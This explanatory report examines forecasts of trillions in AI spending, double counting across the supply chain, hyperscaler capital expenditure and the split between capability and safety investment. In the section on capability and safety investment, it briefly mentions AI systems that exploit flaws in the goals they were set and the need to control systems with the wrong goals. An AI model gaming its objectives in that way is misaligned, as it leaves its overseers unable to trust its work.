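# Forecasts of Trillions in AI Spending, and the Balance Between Capability and Safety Investment

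## What counts as AI spending, capability investment and safety investment

The market research company Gartner forecasts that worldwide spending on artificial intelligence will reach about $4 trillion in 2027, up from about $2.7 trillion in 2026. It expects about 59% of the 2027 total to go to infrastructure (servers, chips, networks and devices) and most of the rest to software and services.

A total like this adds up many different payments and counts some of the same money more than once. It doesn't show the two smaller sums that matter most for the risks of AI: what developers spend to make AI systems more capable, and what anyone spends to keep those systems from causing serious harm.

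### Five measures that people confuse

Market researchers define AI spending as everything buyers pay for AI hardware, software and services in a year. In The Next Platform's *Dicing, Slicing, And Augmenting Gartner’s AI Spending Forecast* (2025), John-David Lovelock, the analyst who compiles Gartner's figures, called them "a spending forecast, not a value-add projection". National accounts avoid counting the same output twice by adding up value added, which is each company's sales minus what it paid its suppliers. Gartner's total can count the same output more than once because it adds up sales.

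Capital expenditure (capex) is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The most often quoted figure covers the American hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives it as $794 billion for 2026. That figure includes some spending on ordinary cloud computing and leaves out private companies and firms outside the United States. To estimate AI investment, Goldman's economists subtracted the hyperscalers' 2022 capex, counted the rest as AI, and added the missing companies. They arrived at about $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. They concede that some of their assumptions are hard to verify, though two cross-checks gave similar results.

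A research and development (R&D) budget pays for the researchers' salaries, data and compute needed to build and study new models. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Venture funding is money that investors give a company in exchange for a stake in it. The company may spend that money later or never, so Gartner (2025) described venture funding as a tailwind for AI spending rather than part of it. AI revenue is the money that sellers of AI receive.

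One company's accounts show how much these can differ. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first detailed finances in October 2026, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The figures below come from two analyses of the prospectus, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) and *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

| Measure | Anthropic, January to June 2026 |
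|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion |
| Compute bill | $8.9 billion, most of it for R&D and less than a third for serving customers |
| Capex | $482 million |
| Funding | $65 billion, from a single round in May |

Treating Anthropic's funding as spending would overstate its outlays several times over. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Capex understates Anthropic's spending. It is tiny because the company has rented nearly all its compute, and rent is an operating cost for the tenant, while the servers appear in the landlord's capex. Anthropic has now begun to buy some chips itself, so its capex may jump even if its compute use does not.

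### Who pays whom

The money starts with a business that pays a software company for a subscription. The software company pays a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, each time its product uses one of those models. The developer buys compute from a hyperscaler or a neocloud, a newer company whose main business is renting out AI chips. The cloud company buys servers from a manufacturer such as Dell, which buys the chips inside them from a chipmaker such as Nvidia. Large cloud companies also buy chips directly.

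The same few companies appear at several points in the chain of spending. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, uses accounts made public through the press. It reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025, against revenue of $13.07 billion, and paid nearly half of those costs to Microsoft. Microsoft in turn rents computing capacity from others. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (2026), a research note on a personal website, reports that Microsoft supplied 67% of the revenue of the neocloud CoreWeave and resold CoreWeave's capacity under its own name.

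Anthropic rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The first three are also its investors, customers and competitors (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If Amazon buys a stake in Anthropic and Anthropic spends the cash on Amazon's servers, the same money appears as venture funding, as Anthropic's compute cost and as Amazon's cloud revenue.

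Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic books the customer's whole payment as revenue and the marketplace's cut as a sales and marketing cost. If the marketplace also books its cut as revenue, a $100 sale with a hypothetical $20 cut adds $120 to the industry's combined revenue.

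### One server, counted three times

In an example with illustrative prices, a cloud company buys a server for $300,000 that lasts four years and rents it to a frontier developer for $100,000 a year. The developer runs a model on it and sells the output inside a software subscription, for which business customers pay $125,000 a year.

| Payment | First year | All four years |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company buys the server | $300,000 | $300,000 |
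| Developer rents the server | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Businesses pay for the subscription | $125,000 | $500,000 |
| Sum of all payments | $525,000 | $1,200,000 |

Over the four years, the final customers pay $500,000, and everyone else in the chain is paid out of that. Counting value added gives the same total: $300,000 for the hardware, $100,000 for the cloud company's margin and $100,000 for the developer's. Adding hardware sales to software sales gives $800,000, but this counts the server twice, once as a purchase and once as part of the subscription price. Including the rental as well brings the total to $1.2 million and counts the server three times.

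The whole purchase also falls in the first year, when the subscribers have paid only $125,000. During a building boom, hardware sales therefore far exceed the sales meant to pay for the hardware.

All three payments can enter Gartner's total. Its infrastructure category, as set out in May 2026, includes both servers and rented server capacity, and software is a separate category. The overlap from rentals looks small, since Gartner (2026) put rented AI capacity at only $42 billion for 2026, less than 2% of all AI spending. The Next Platform had found an earlier edition's rental figure surprisingly low, given how much compute the big developers rent. When a hyperscaler keeps a server for its own products, there is no rental to count, so the server is counted twice instead of three times. Lovelock's example was Microsoft's assistant Copilot, whose revenue Gartner records under email and authoring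 software. The overlap between hardware and the software and services that run on it is probably larger than the overlap from rentals, and its size depends on how much of each software price pays for servers.

Chips can also be counted twice, once as the chipmaker's sales and again in the sales of companies that build equipment with them. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* counts roughly $77 billion of annualized AI revenue reported by Dell, Supermicro and two other equipment makers. Subtracting the chips already counted as sales by Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom leaves about $10.75 billion. The Next Platform infers that Gartner avoids this double counting, but Lovelock did not explicitly say so.

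Published estimates of the AI market differ partly because of double counting and partly because they include different things. For 2025, they ranged from $37 billion, a survey-based estimate of what American businesses deliberately spent on generative AI, to Gartner's $1.478 trillion, which includes the full price of any phone or computer with AI features. Neither figure is wrong, and a supplier sizing its market can tolerate some double counting. But a comparison with national income or safety budgets needs a measure that counts each dollar once, such as capital expenditure excluding leases.

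### Years, running totals and prices

Annual and cumulative spending figures are easy to confuse. Goldman's $1 trillion is for one year, but its economists also give a cumulative figure of $1.8 trillion invested from 2022 to the end of 2026. Analysts expect the hyperscalers to spend between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion in each year from 2027 to 2030, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. That totals about $4.6 trillion, which is close to Gartner's $4 trillion but not comparable with it, because the total covers four years of hyperscaler spending and Gartner's figure is for 2027 alone.

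Forlini totals the commitments for future compute in Anthropic's prospectus at $542 billion to $567 billion. Some of these agreements last as long as 20 years. Tully gets $630 billion by adding up a different set of contracts from the same prospectus.

Doubling a half-year figure to estimate a full year is also unreliable in a market growing this fast. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $9.9 billion for July to September 2026, according to the investment research site Sacra, more than in the previous six months combined.

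Nominal dollars are the dollars people paid, while real dollars adjust for changes in prices. Gartner expects sales of AI servers to rise from $527.6 billion in 2026 to $957.2 billion in 2027, an 81% increase in nominal terms. It attributes part of the growth to "memflation", the rise in server prices as memory chips get more expensive. If server prices rose by 25% (an invented figure), buyers would get only about 45% more servers. Adjusting instead for general inflation of, say, 3% would leave growth of 76%. The server price is the right adjustment for measuring how much equipment the money bought. General inflation is better for measuring what society gave up to buy it, or for comparing the sum with what an earlier century spent on railways.

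### Capability investment and safety investment

Capability investment is money spent to make AI systems able to do more. It covers the compute for training new models, the many experiments that come before a training run, the data, and the pay of the people who do the work. Safety investment is money spent on research, testing and oversight meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

Technical safety research has a fairly settled core. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it from philosophical arguments about human extinction to a list of research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Those problems include systems that exploit flaws in the goals they were set and the difficulty of supervising work that people cannot easily check. Three lines of work grew out of that agenda, namely alignment (trying to give a system the intended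 goals), control (trying to limit the damage if it has the wrong ones) and interpretability (examining what goes on inside the model).

Capability and safety research also differ in what counts as success. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), capability researchers have to show that a system can do something, while safety researchers have to show that nobody can make it do certain things. A score of 99.9% is an excellent result for capability researchers, but safety researchers need to study the remaining 0.1%.

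Most AI spending is neither capability investment nor safety investment. In its May edition, Gartner (2026) divided the expected 2026 total into 55% infrastructure, 23% services and 17% software, with the small remainder split among cybersecurity, AI models, development tools and data. Services include the consultants who help a company use AI, and much of the software is existing products with AI features added. AI models made up 1.3%, which covers what customers pay to use models rather than what developers spend to build them. Servers are harder to classify because the same machine can be used both to train new models and to answer customers' questions. But even if every AI server sold in 2026 were used only for research and training, servers would account for only about a fifth of the total.

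Gartner's table does not list safety research separately. Developers do most of their safety work in-house, so there is no sale to record, and its cost is included in the same R&D budgets as capability work. For the same reason, not all of Anthropic's R&D compute is capability investment.

### Hard cases

A project can be classified as capability or safety investment by its purpose or by its effect. A safety purpose is easy to claim but hard to check. On effect, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes that safety researchers aim to improve the balance of safety to capability, since a general gain in capability can make a system either safer or more dangerous. The two tests classify the cases below differently.

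**Training a model to follow instructions.** In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they preferred. Many researchers regard this as alignment work, and a model that ignores what its operators want is a hazard, but the training also makes the model sellable. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that companies want helpful models that do not insult people, whether or not they worry about catastrophe. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) classes the method as a way to adapt a model to a domain and says it is not guaranteed to remove unsafe abilities the model already had.

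*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, based on a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked how closely the models' ranking on various safety tests matched their ranking by capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which tests how well a model answers in conversation, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these two "alignment" scores rose with capability about as much as capability scores do. This is good evidence against counting a better score as a safety gain, but weaker evidence against counting the training method as safety work, since parts of it may prevent harms that neither test measures. It is sensible to count general instruction training as capability investment, and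 to count as safety only the part aimed at serious harm, such as training a model to refuse help with weapons.

**Security.** Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft is a safety measure because a thief could remove the safeguards. It also protects a trade secret worth billions, so any company would pay for it. Gartner's figure for AI cybersecurity, $51 billion in 2026, is for a sales category and doesn't show how much of that money goes toward preventing serious harm from AI.

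**Content filters.** A single team often maintains both the filters that block instructions for making a pathogen, which belong under safety, and those that block swearing, which protect the brand. Tallies of safety spending also leave out the sales a company loses when it cuts off customers for breaking its usage policies. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its policies.

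Some safety evaluations also guide product work. For example, a developer may test whether a new model can break into a computer network. The safety team needs the result to decide whether the model is fit for release, and the product team wants it because customers pay for models that are good at finding security holes. Suppose the tests cost $10 million and the product team would have paid $6 million of that anyway. An accountant who classifies spending by purpose might record all $10 million as safety investment, while one who counts only the spending added because of safety concerns would record $4 million. The second figure is closer to what most people want to know, but it depends on a guess about what the company would otherwise have spent, which outsiders can rarely check.

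## Analysts' forecasts of AI spending

Analysts have four main ways of forecasting AI spending. Market researchers add up the sales they expect in every category of AI product. Supply-side models start from the chips that chipmakers are likely to sell and work out the buildings and power those chips will need. Demand models start from how much computing the world will want. The simplest method adds up what the biggest buyers say they plan to spend. For 2027 the results range from about $1 trillion to $4 trillion, mostly because the forecasters count different things.

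### Market totals

Infrastructure makes up $2.4 trillion of the $4.05 trillion that Gartner forecast for 2027 in its November 2026 edition. The other eight categories appear in a table reprinted by a Chinese technology news site, in IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026). Services come to $746 billion and software to $649 billion. The remaining six add up to only about 6% of the total:

- AI cybersecurity, $86 billion
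- AI agents and assistants, $67 billion
- generative AI models, $51 billion
- platforms for data science and machine learning, $35 billion
- platforms for developing AI applications, $12 billion
- AI data, $6 billion

Infrastructure accounts for almost two-thirds of the growth between 2026 and 2027, and AI servers alone for a third.

Gartner's infrastructure category includes devices as well as servers, networks, processors and rented AI capacity. Servers make up $957 billion of it, and rented AI capacity, which Gartner forecast separately in August, another $66 billion. That leaves almost $1.4 trillion for networks, processors and devices. The public summary doesn't break down this remainder, but the September 2025 edition listed devices separately. In it, Gartner forecast 2026 spending of $393 billion on smartphones with generative AI and $144 billion on AI PCs, together more than a quarter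 of that edition's 2026 total.

The total is a poor measure of how much extra money AI has drawn into the economy, because it includes purchases that people would have made anyway, such as a new phone to replace a broken one.

As in the May edition, the forecast has no category for safety research. The closest in name is AI cybersecurity, a market for security products that Gartner expects to grow by 69% in 2027. The software category includes new platforms that "manage and govern AI across the business", according to Gartner's Lovelock. A company might buy such a platform to keep track of the AI systems its staff use.

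### From chip sales to data centers

Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, estimated that spending on AI infrastructure will total about $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031. Both work at the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, which is separate from the bank's research department. They started with Wall Street analysts' forecasts, as of March 3, 2026, of Nvidia's data center revenue. They assumed that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI compute and scaled up its revenue to estimate the total, which was $494 billion for 2026. For 2031, they simply assumed 5% growth.

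They then worked out what the chips would need around them. Their published assumptions allow a rough reconstruction of the 2026 figure:

1. At $80,500 per chip, including the server equipment around it, $494 billion buys about 6.1 million chips.
2. At 3,000 watts each, the chips need about 18.4 gigawatts of power. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.
3. Existing sites provide 15% of the space, which leaves about 15.6 gigawatts of data centers to build. At $15 million per megawatt, these cost about $235 billion, close to the $232 billion that Lee and Greenbaum give.
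4. New power supply, at $2,500 per kilowatt, adds $39 billion.

(They also list a 20% allowance for cooling and other overheads. Adding it here would overshoot their result, so the 3,000 watts may already include it.)

Forecast AI spending totals $765 billion in 2026 and rises to $1.6 trillion a year by 2031. Over those six years, $5.1 trillion goes to chips and servers, $2.1 trillion to data centers and $0.4 trillion to power.

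The model starts from expected chip sales, so it can't be used to test whether customers will want all this computing. If the analysts who follow Nvidia are too optimistic about those sales, the model's estimate of spending on buildings and power will be too high in the same proportion. Lee and Greenbaum call their work a scenario framework, not a forecast. They wanted to find out which assumptions matter most, and identified four: how long chips last, what data centers cost, how the systems are designed, and how long shortages delay construction.

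**Data center cost.** Ordinary cloud data centers used to cost about $10 million per megawatt. AI data centers now cost $15 million to $20 million per megawatt, because a rack of recent AI chips draws about 130 to 200 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for an ordinary cloud rack, and needs liquid cooling and heavier electrical equipment. Data centers would cost $1.6 trillion over six years at $11 million per megawatt, and $2.7 trillion at $19 million. The $1.1 trillion difference is about 15% of the $7.6 trillion total. This range leaves out another possible increase in costs, since some developers are finding that data centers designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the next generation of chips.

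**System design.** Buyers can replace some of Nvidia's chips with custom chips built for particular tasks. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its data center chip revenue as gross profit, so the possible savings are large. But cheaper chips reduce total spending only if buyers don't spend the savings on more compute. Suppose that $60 billion of custom chips can do the work of $100 billion of Nvidia's (invented figures). A company that needs a fixed amount of compute saves $40 billion, while one that wants as much compute as it can afford still spends $100 billion and gets two-thirds more. Lee and Greenbaum's baseline is closer to the second case, so a shift to custom chips changes who earns the profit but has little effect on total spending.

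**Bottlenecks.** Grid connections, permits, skilled workers and equipment such as transformers are in short supply. In the baseline, these shortages delay spending without reducing it. But if enough projects stalled at once, investors might doubt that revenue would arrive in time, and companies might cancel or shrink their plans. Lee and Greenbaum thought conditions were closer to simple delay, "though the buffer is not wide". Even a delay matters for a single-year forecast, because money expected in 2027 may be spent in 2028 instead.

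### How chip life changes the total

Companies usually expect AI chips to last four to six years. Lee and Greenbaum call this the most influential assumption of all and write that small changes in it can shift total investment by hundreds of billions of dollars. But their published calculation shows only the effect on depreciation, the cost of an asset spread over the years of its use. A $50,000 chip costs $10,000 a year if it lasts five years and about $16,700 a year if it lasts three.

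Depreciation on all the chips in the model totals $3.0 trillion through the end of 2031 if chips last five years, and $4.0 trillion if they last three. Capital expenditure is $7.6 trillion in both cases, because it depends on Nvidia's expected sales. For the same spending, buyers would end 2031 with working chips that had cost $4.6 trillion under the five-year life, but only $3.1 trillion under the three-year life.

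Chip life does change investment if buyers want a fixed amount of working compute, since they must then replace chips that wear out or become too expensive to run. The following illustration uses the model's yearly figures, but Lee and Greenbaum did not make this calculation. Suppose buyers want the same stock of working chips that the baseline would give them with a five-year life. If chips last five years, buyers replace only those bought in 2026, for $494 billion, before the end of 2031. If chips last three years, buyers must also replace those bought in 2027, for $661 billion, and those bought in 2028, for $808 billion. Replacement spending rises from $0.49 trillion to $1.96 trillion, which adds about $1.5 trillion to total investment.

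| Chip life | Depreciation to 2031, with purchases fixed (Lee and Greenbaum) | Replacements by 2031, with working compute fixed (illustration) | Total investment, 2026 to 2031, with working compute fixed (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $4.0 trillion | $1.96 trillion | $9.1 trillion |
| 4 years | $3.5 trillion | $1.16 trillion | $8.3 trillion |
| 5 years | $3.0 trillion | $0.49 trillion | $7.6 trillion |
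| 6 years | $2.6 trillion | None | $7.1 trillion |
| 7 years | $2.2 trillion | None | $7.1 trillion |

The illustration excludes chips bought before 2026 and assumes that a replacement costs as much as the original, although new chips usually do more for the same money. If a replacement provided the same compute at half the price, a three-year chip life would add about $0.7 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion. A shorter life also makes each year of compute more expensive, so some buyers would use less.

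The evidence on how long chips last is mixed. Nvidia releases a new design every year, and each is so much better that owners have a reason to replace their chips early. But rental prices for two older Nvidia chips, the A100 and H100, were still high enough in early 2026 to suggest a life of at least five or six years. Lee and Greenbaum caution that a shortage of compute may be holding those prices up. If so, the older chips could lose value quickly once supply catches up.

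### From gigawatts to dollars

In April 2025, the consulting firm McKinsey estimated global demand for data center capacity in 2030 and then what it would cost to meet it. In the middle scenario of McKinsey's *The cost of compute*, companies add 125 gigawatts of capacity for AI between 2025 and 2030 at a cost of $5.2 trillion, or about $42 billion per gigawatt. Of that cost, 60% is for chips and other computing hardware, 25% for power, cooling and electrical equipment, and 15% for land and construction. A McKinsey chart description, *Data center demands*, shows annual additions rising from 13 gigawatts in 2025 to 31 gigawatts in 2030.

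If demand grows faster, McKinsey expects 205 gigawatts of added capacity and $7.9 trillion in spending. If supply problems, new technology or politics hold growth back, it expects 78 gigawatts and $3.7 trillion. The highest total is more than twice the lowest, a far wider range than Lee and Greenbaum get from varying the cost of data centers. Uncertainty about how much computing people will want is probably larger than uncertainty about what it costs to build.

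The forecasts depend heavily on how usage changes as AI becomes more efficient. McKinsey cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported in early 2025 that its V3 model had cut training costs about 18-fold and inference costs about 36-fold compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Savings on that scale could make most of the planned data centers unnecessary if people kept using AI in the same way. McKinsey assumed that developers would use the savings for more experiments and training, leaving overall demand almost unchanged. Lee and Greenbaum make much the same assumption about cheaper chips. Both forecasts would be too high if efficiency improved quickly and usage did not increase.

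The $5.2 trillion is also an estimate of what it would take to meet demand, not a prediction of what companies will spend. McKinsey interviewed dozens of clients and found chief executives reluctant to invest as much as possible because they could not see far enough ahead. The estimate leaves out what cloud companies spend on data center software and what developers spend on training and research, since McKinsey could not separate these from ordinary R&D. It therefore omits much of the capability investment that matters for AI risk. The "$7 trillion" in the article's subtitle is rounded and includes another $1.5 trillion for data centers that do not run AI.

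### Adding up company plans

Large listed companies regularly give investors guidance on how much they expect to spend over the coming year. Analysts can add up this guidance to get a forecast that stays close to real budgets. The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce does this for nine cloud companies, the American companies Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026), TrendForce raised its total because several American companies had raised their guidance. Microsoft's new figure was $190 billion, of which about $25 billion came from rising component costs.

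TrendForce's October forecast puts the nine companies' capital expenditure at $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). These sums cover everything the companies build or buy for the long term, including Amazon's warehouses. TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 growth from 50% to 60% for three reasons: complete servers will cost more, shortages are raising component prices, and some suppliers want payment in advance. None of these adds computing power, and advance payments only move spending from a later year to an earlier one.

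TrendForce's server forecast also implies higher prices. It expects shipments of AI servers to grow by almost 36% in 2027 and their total value to grow by more than 90%, from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion. The average price would therefore rise by about 41%. Part of the increase reflects better machines, since customers are switching to whole racks of the newest chips. EconoTimes reports that actual worldwide revenue from servers of all kinds rose 52% in the second quarter of 2026, while the number sold rose only 15.4%. But Dell attributed the doubling of its AI server revenue in the quarter to July mainly to selling more units.

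Memory chips are the main cause of the price increases, but TrendForce's estimate of their cost is hard to accept. In *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), TrendForce forecasts that DRAM and NAND flash memory will take 47% of the cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027. In dollars, 68% of the October total would be more than $1 trillion, about as much as TrendForce expects all the world's servers, including their processors, to sell for in 2027. Cloud companies may buy some memory separately or pay for later deliveries, which would explain part of the discrepancy. Even so, Lee and Greenbaum's model puts about a third of investment into buildings and power, so spending 68% on memory would leave nothing for processors.

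Two divisions of the financial information company S&P Global have published totals for the American companies. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports that stock analysts expect five hyperscalers to spend another $5.3 trillion by 2030. This is close to the consensus figures Vanguard compiled, which come to about $0.8 trillion for 2026 and $4.6 trillion for 2027 to 2030.

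Companies seldom give guidance more than a year or so ahead, so the later years in such totals depend on the analysts' own assumptions. According to *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026), S&P Global Ratings generally assumes a turning point in 2028, with AI revenue growing faster and capital expenditure growing more slowly. Vanguard's figures show almost no growth in spending after 2027.

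### Goldman's worldwide estimate

In August 2026, Goldman Sachs' research department estimated that worldwide AI investment would be about $1 trillion that year. It also started from company spending, but included many more companies. This raises the risk of double counting, and the department's economists warn about leases in particular. Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of servers and leases them to a hyperscaler for most of their useful life. The hyperscaler may include the lease in its own capital expenditure. Adding the two companies' figures would then give $2 billion of investment for $1 billion of servers. The economists removed such leases where they could, but some companies do not report them separately from the equipment they buy.

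They therefore checked the result in two other ways. First, they measured how far the profits and forecasts of listed companies involved in the AI build-out had risen above analysts' 2022 projections. Second, they used government investment statistics and trade data. Both checks gave nearly the same totals, and neither depends on adding up companies' leases, so a large error from that source is unlikely.

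Goldman's economists estimate that AI investment will rise from 0.9% of world GDP in 2026 to 1.3% in 2027, and in the United States from 1.8% to 2.5% of GDP. If 0.9% is $1 trillion, 1.3% of a slightly larger world economy is roughly $1.5 trillion. The economists extended their 2026 estimate to get these percentages, and they mention that Goldman's stock strategists consider the analyst consensus for 2027 too low.

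### Why the figures differ

| Forecaster | What is counted | Years | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | All purchases of AI hardware, software and services, including phones and PCs | 2027 | $4.05 trillion | November 2026 |
| TrendForce, reported by EconoTimes | All capital expenditure of nine American and Chinese cloud companies | 2027 | More than $1.5 trillion | October 2026 |
| Goldman Sachs | AI investment by companies worldwide | 2026 | About $1 trillion | August 2026 |
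| Goldman Sachs | AI investment by companies worldwide | 2027 | 1.3% of world GDP, roughly $1.5 trillion | August 2026 |
| S&P Global Ratings | All capital expenditure of six American companies | 2027 | More than $1.3 trillion | August 2026 |
| S&P Global | All capital expenditure of five hyperscalers, from analysts' estimates | To 2030 | $5.3 trillion | September 2026 |
| Lee and Greenbaum | AI chips, data centers and power supply | 2026 to 2031 | $7.6 trillion | April 2026 |
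| McKinsey | Data centers for AI, including hardware and power | 2025 to 2030 | $5.2 trillion (range $3.7 trillion to $7.9 trillion) | April 2025 |

Gartner's total for 2027 is more than twice TrendForce's, but it includes $1.65 trillion of spending outside infrastructure, and its infrastructure category includes consumer devices that cloud companies don't buy. The two firms' forecasts are close when they measure the same thing. Gartner expects AI server sales of $957 billion in 2027, and TrendForce expects nearly $920 billion.

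The forecasts by McKinsey and by Lee and Greenbaum are also closer than their totals suggest. The chips in Lee and Greenbaum's model would draw about 190 gigawatts, which works out at $40 billion per gigawatt, compared with McKinsey's $42 billion. Nearly half of the $2.4 trillion gap between the totals arises because Lee and Greenbaum's forecast starts and ends a year later, so it leaves out 2025 and includes 2031, when spending is much higher. Over the five years that both cover, Lee and Greenbaum forecast about $6.0 trillion and McKinsey about $4.7 trillion, if McKinsey's cost per gigawatt stays constant. The rest of the gap comes from a disagreement about how much capacity companies will add.

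Some other gaps also reflect real disagreements or outdated forecasts. Lee and Greenbaum forecast $1.0 trillion of investment in 2027, while figures from their colleagues in Goldman's research department imply about $1.5 trillion. The two groups count slightly different things, but the lower figure also uses Nvidia estimates from March, before the cloud companies raised their spending plans. Lee and Greenbaum expected swings in memory prices to have only a modest effect on the six-year total, because manufacturers would expand supply. Six months later, TrendForce raised its 2027 forecast largely because of component prices. Both could still be right if prices fall again before 2031.

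The forecasts share many inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. McKinsey's demand model uses reports from Nvidia and the research firms Gartner and IDC. Lee and Greenbaum use analysts' estimates for Nvidia, which depend partly on what the cloud companies plan to buy. If the cloud companies cut their budgets, nearly every forecast in the table would fall.

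### Who makes the forecasts

All of these forecasters do business with the AI industry or its investors. Gartner sells research and advice to technology vendors and their customers, and its November press release also promotes an ebook called *The AI Vendor Race*. McKinsey advises companies that build, equip and power data centers. TrendForce sells market reports to the electronics industry. Goldman Sachs is an investment bank that earns fees by raising money for companies and trading their shares and bonds. The analysts behind S&P Global's $5.3 trillion figure mostly work for banks and brokers with similar interests. S&P Global Ratings collects fees from the borrowers whose debt it rates.

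Forecasts of rapid growth can help sell reports, consulting projects and shares, so their assumptions are worth examining, but that doesn't mean the forecasts are too high. In October 2026 Gartner warned that, by the end of 2030, owners of AI infrastructure could face write-downs on over $3.5 trillion of what they had spent. Lee and Greenbaum's forecast is easier for outsiders to check than Gartner's. They published the prices and quantities in their model, so anyone can change one and recalculate the total, while Gartner offers the detail behind its forecast only to clients.

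## What companies have spent, and how past forecasts held up

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect their combined capital expenditure to reach $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, about three times the 2024 total. Most forecasters did not expect this increase. Wall Street's early estimates were far too low for 2024 and 2025, and those for 2026 will almost certainly prove far too low as well. Gartner has raised its forecast for 2027 by 21% since January.

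### Capital expenditure since 2022

The figures for 2022 to 2025 below are from the companies' annual reports, in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (October guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 58 | 48 | 78 | 128 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195 to 205 |
| Meta | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 to 145 |
| Microsoft (years to June, except 2026) | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | about 170 |

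Amazon's figures are net of proceeds from equipment sales and incentives. Microsoft's figures up to 2025 exclude leases, but its guidance includes them, so the jump in the last column overstates its actual growth.

Amazon cut its capital expenditure by more than a sixth in 2023, and Meta by about an eighth. Spending began to rise steeply in 2024. Amazon attributes its $50.7 billion increase in 2025 mainly to AI.

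In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counted over $210 billion of spending by the four companies in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. All but Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the quarter, meaning they spent more on long-lived assets than their operations brought in.

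### How guidance for 2026 moved

Fitzgerald also recorded what each company told investors to expect for 2026, in billions of dollars:

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175 to 185 | 195 to 205 | 195 to 205 |
| Meta | 115 to 135 | 130 to 145 | 135 to 145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720 to 745 | 720 to 740 |

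Leaving out Microsoft, which had given no figure in January, the midpoint rose by 11% over the year, from $505 billion to $560 billion.

The October total may still be too low. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so their guidance leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter. Alphabet would have to spend $63 billion to $73 billion of that to reach its own range, and Meta $49 billion to $59 billion. Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion. That leaves about $43 billion for Amazon, little more than half of what it spent in the third quarter. If Amazon keeps spending at its third-quarter rate, the four will exceed their combined guidance by roughly $35 billion. Part of this gap arises because Amazon's guidance covers cash spending, while Fitzgerald's count also includes finance leases.

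None of the companies has given a full figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

### What capital expenditure leaves out

Some capital expenditure figures include finance leases, the long leases that accountants treat much like purchases, and others don't. Microsoft's spending in the year to June 2025 was about $65 billion without them and more than $88 billion with them. The difference is smaller for Amazon. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, gives its third-quarter spending as $75.9 billion, about $3 billion less than Fitzgerald's figure.

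Some commitments do not appear in capital expenditure for years. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Its partners are covering about $33 billion of the construction. Fitzgerald was unsure whether even Meta's own share would appear in its capital expenditure. By the end of September, Alphabet had promised $924 billion in future purchases, plus $152 billion for leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. These sums cover many years and include energy and inventory.

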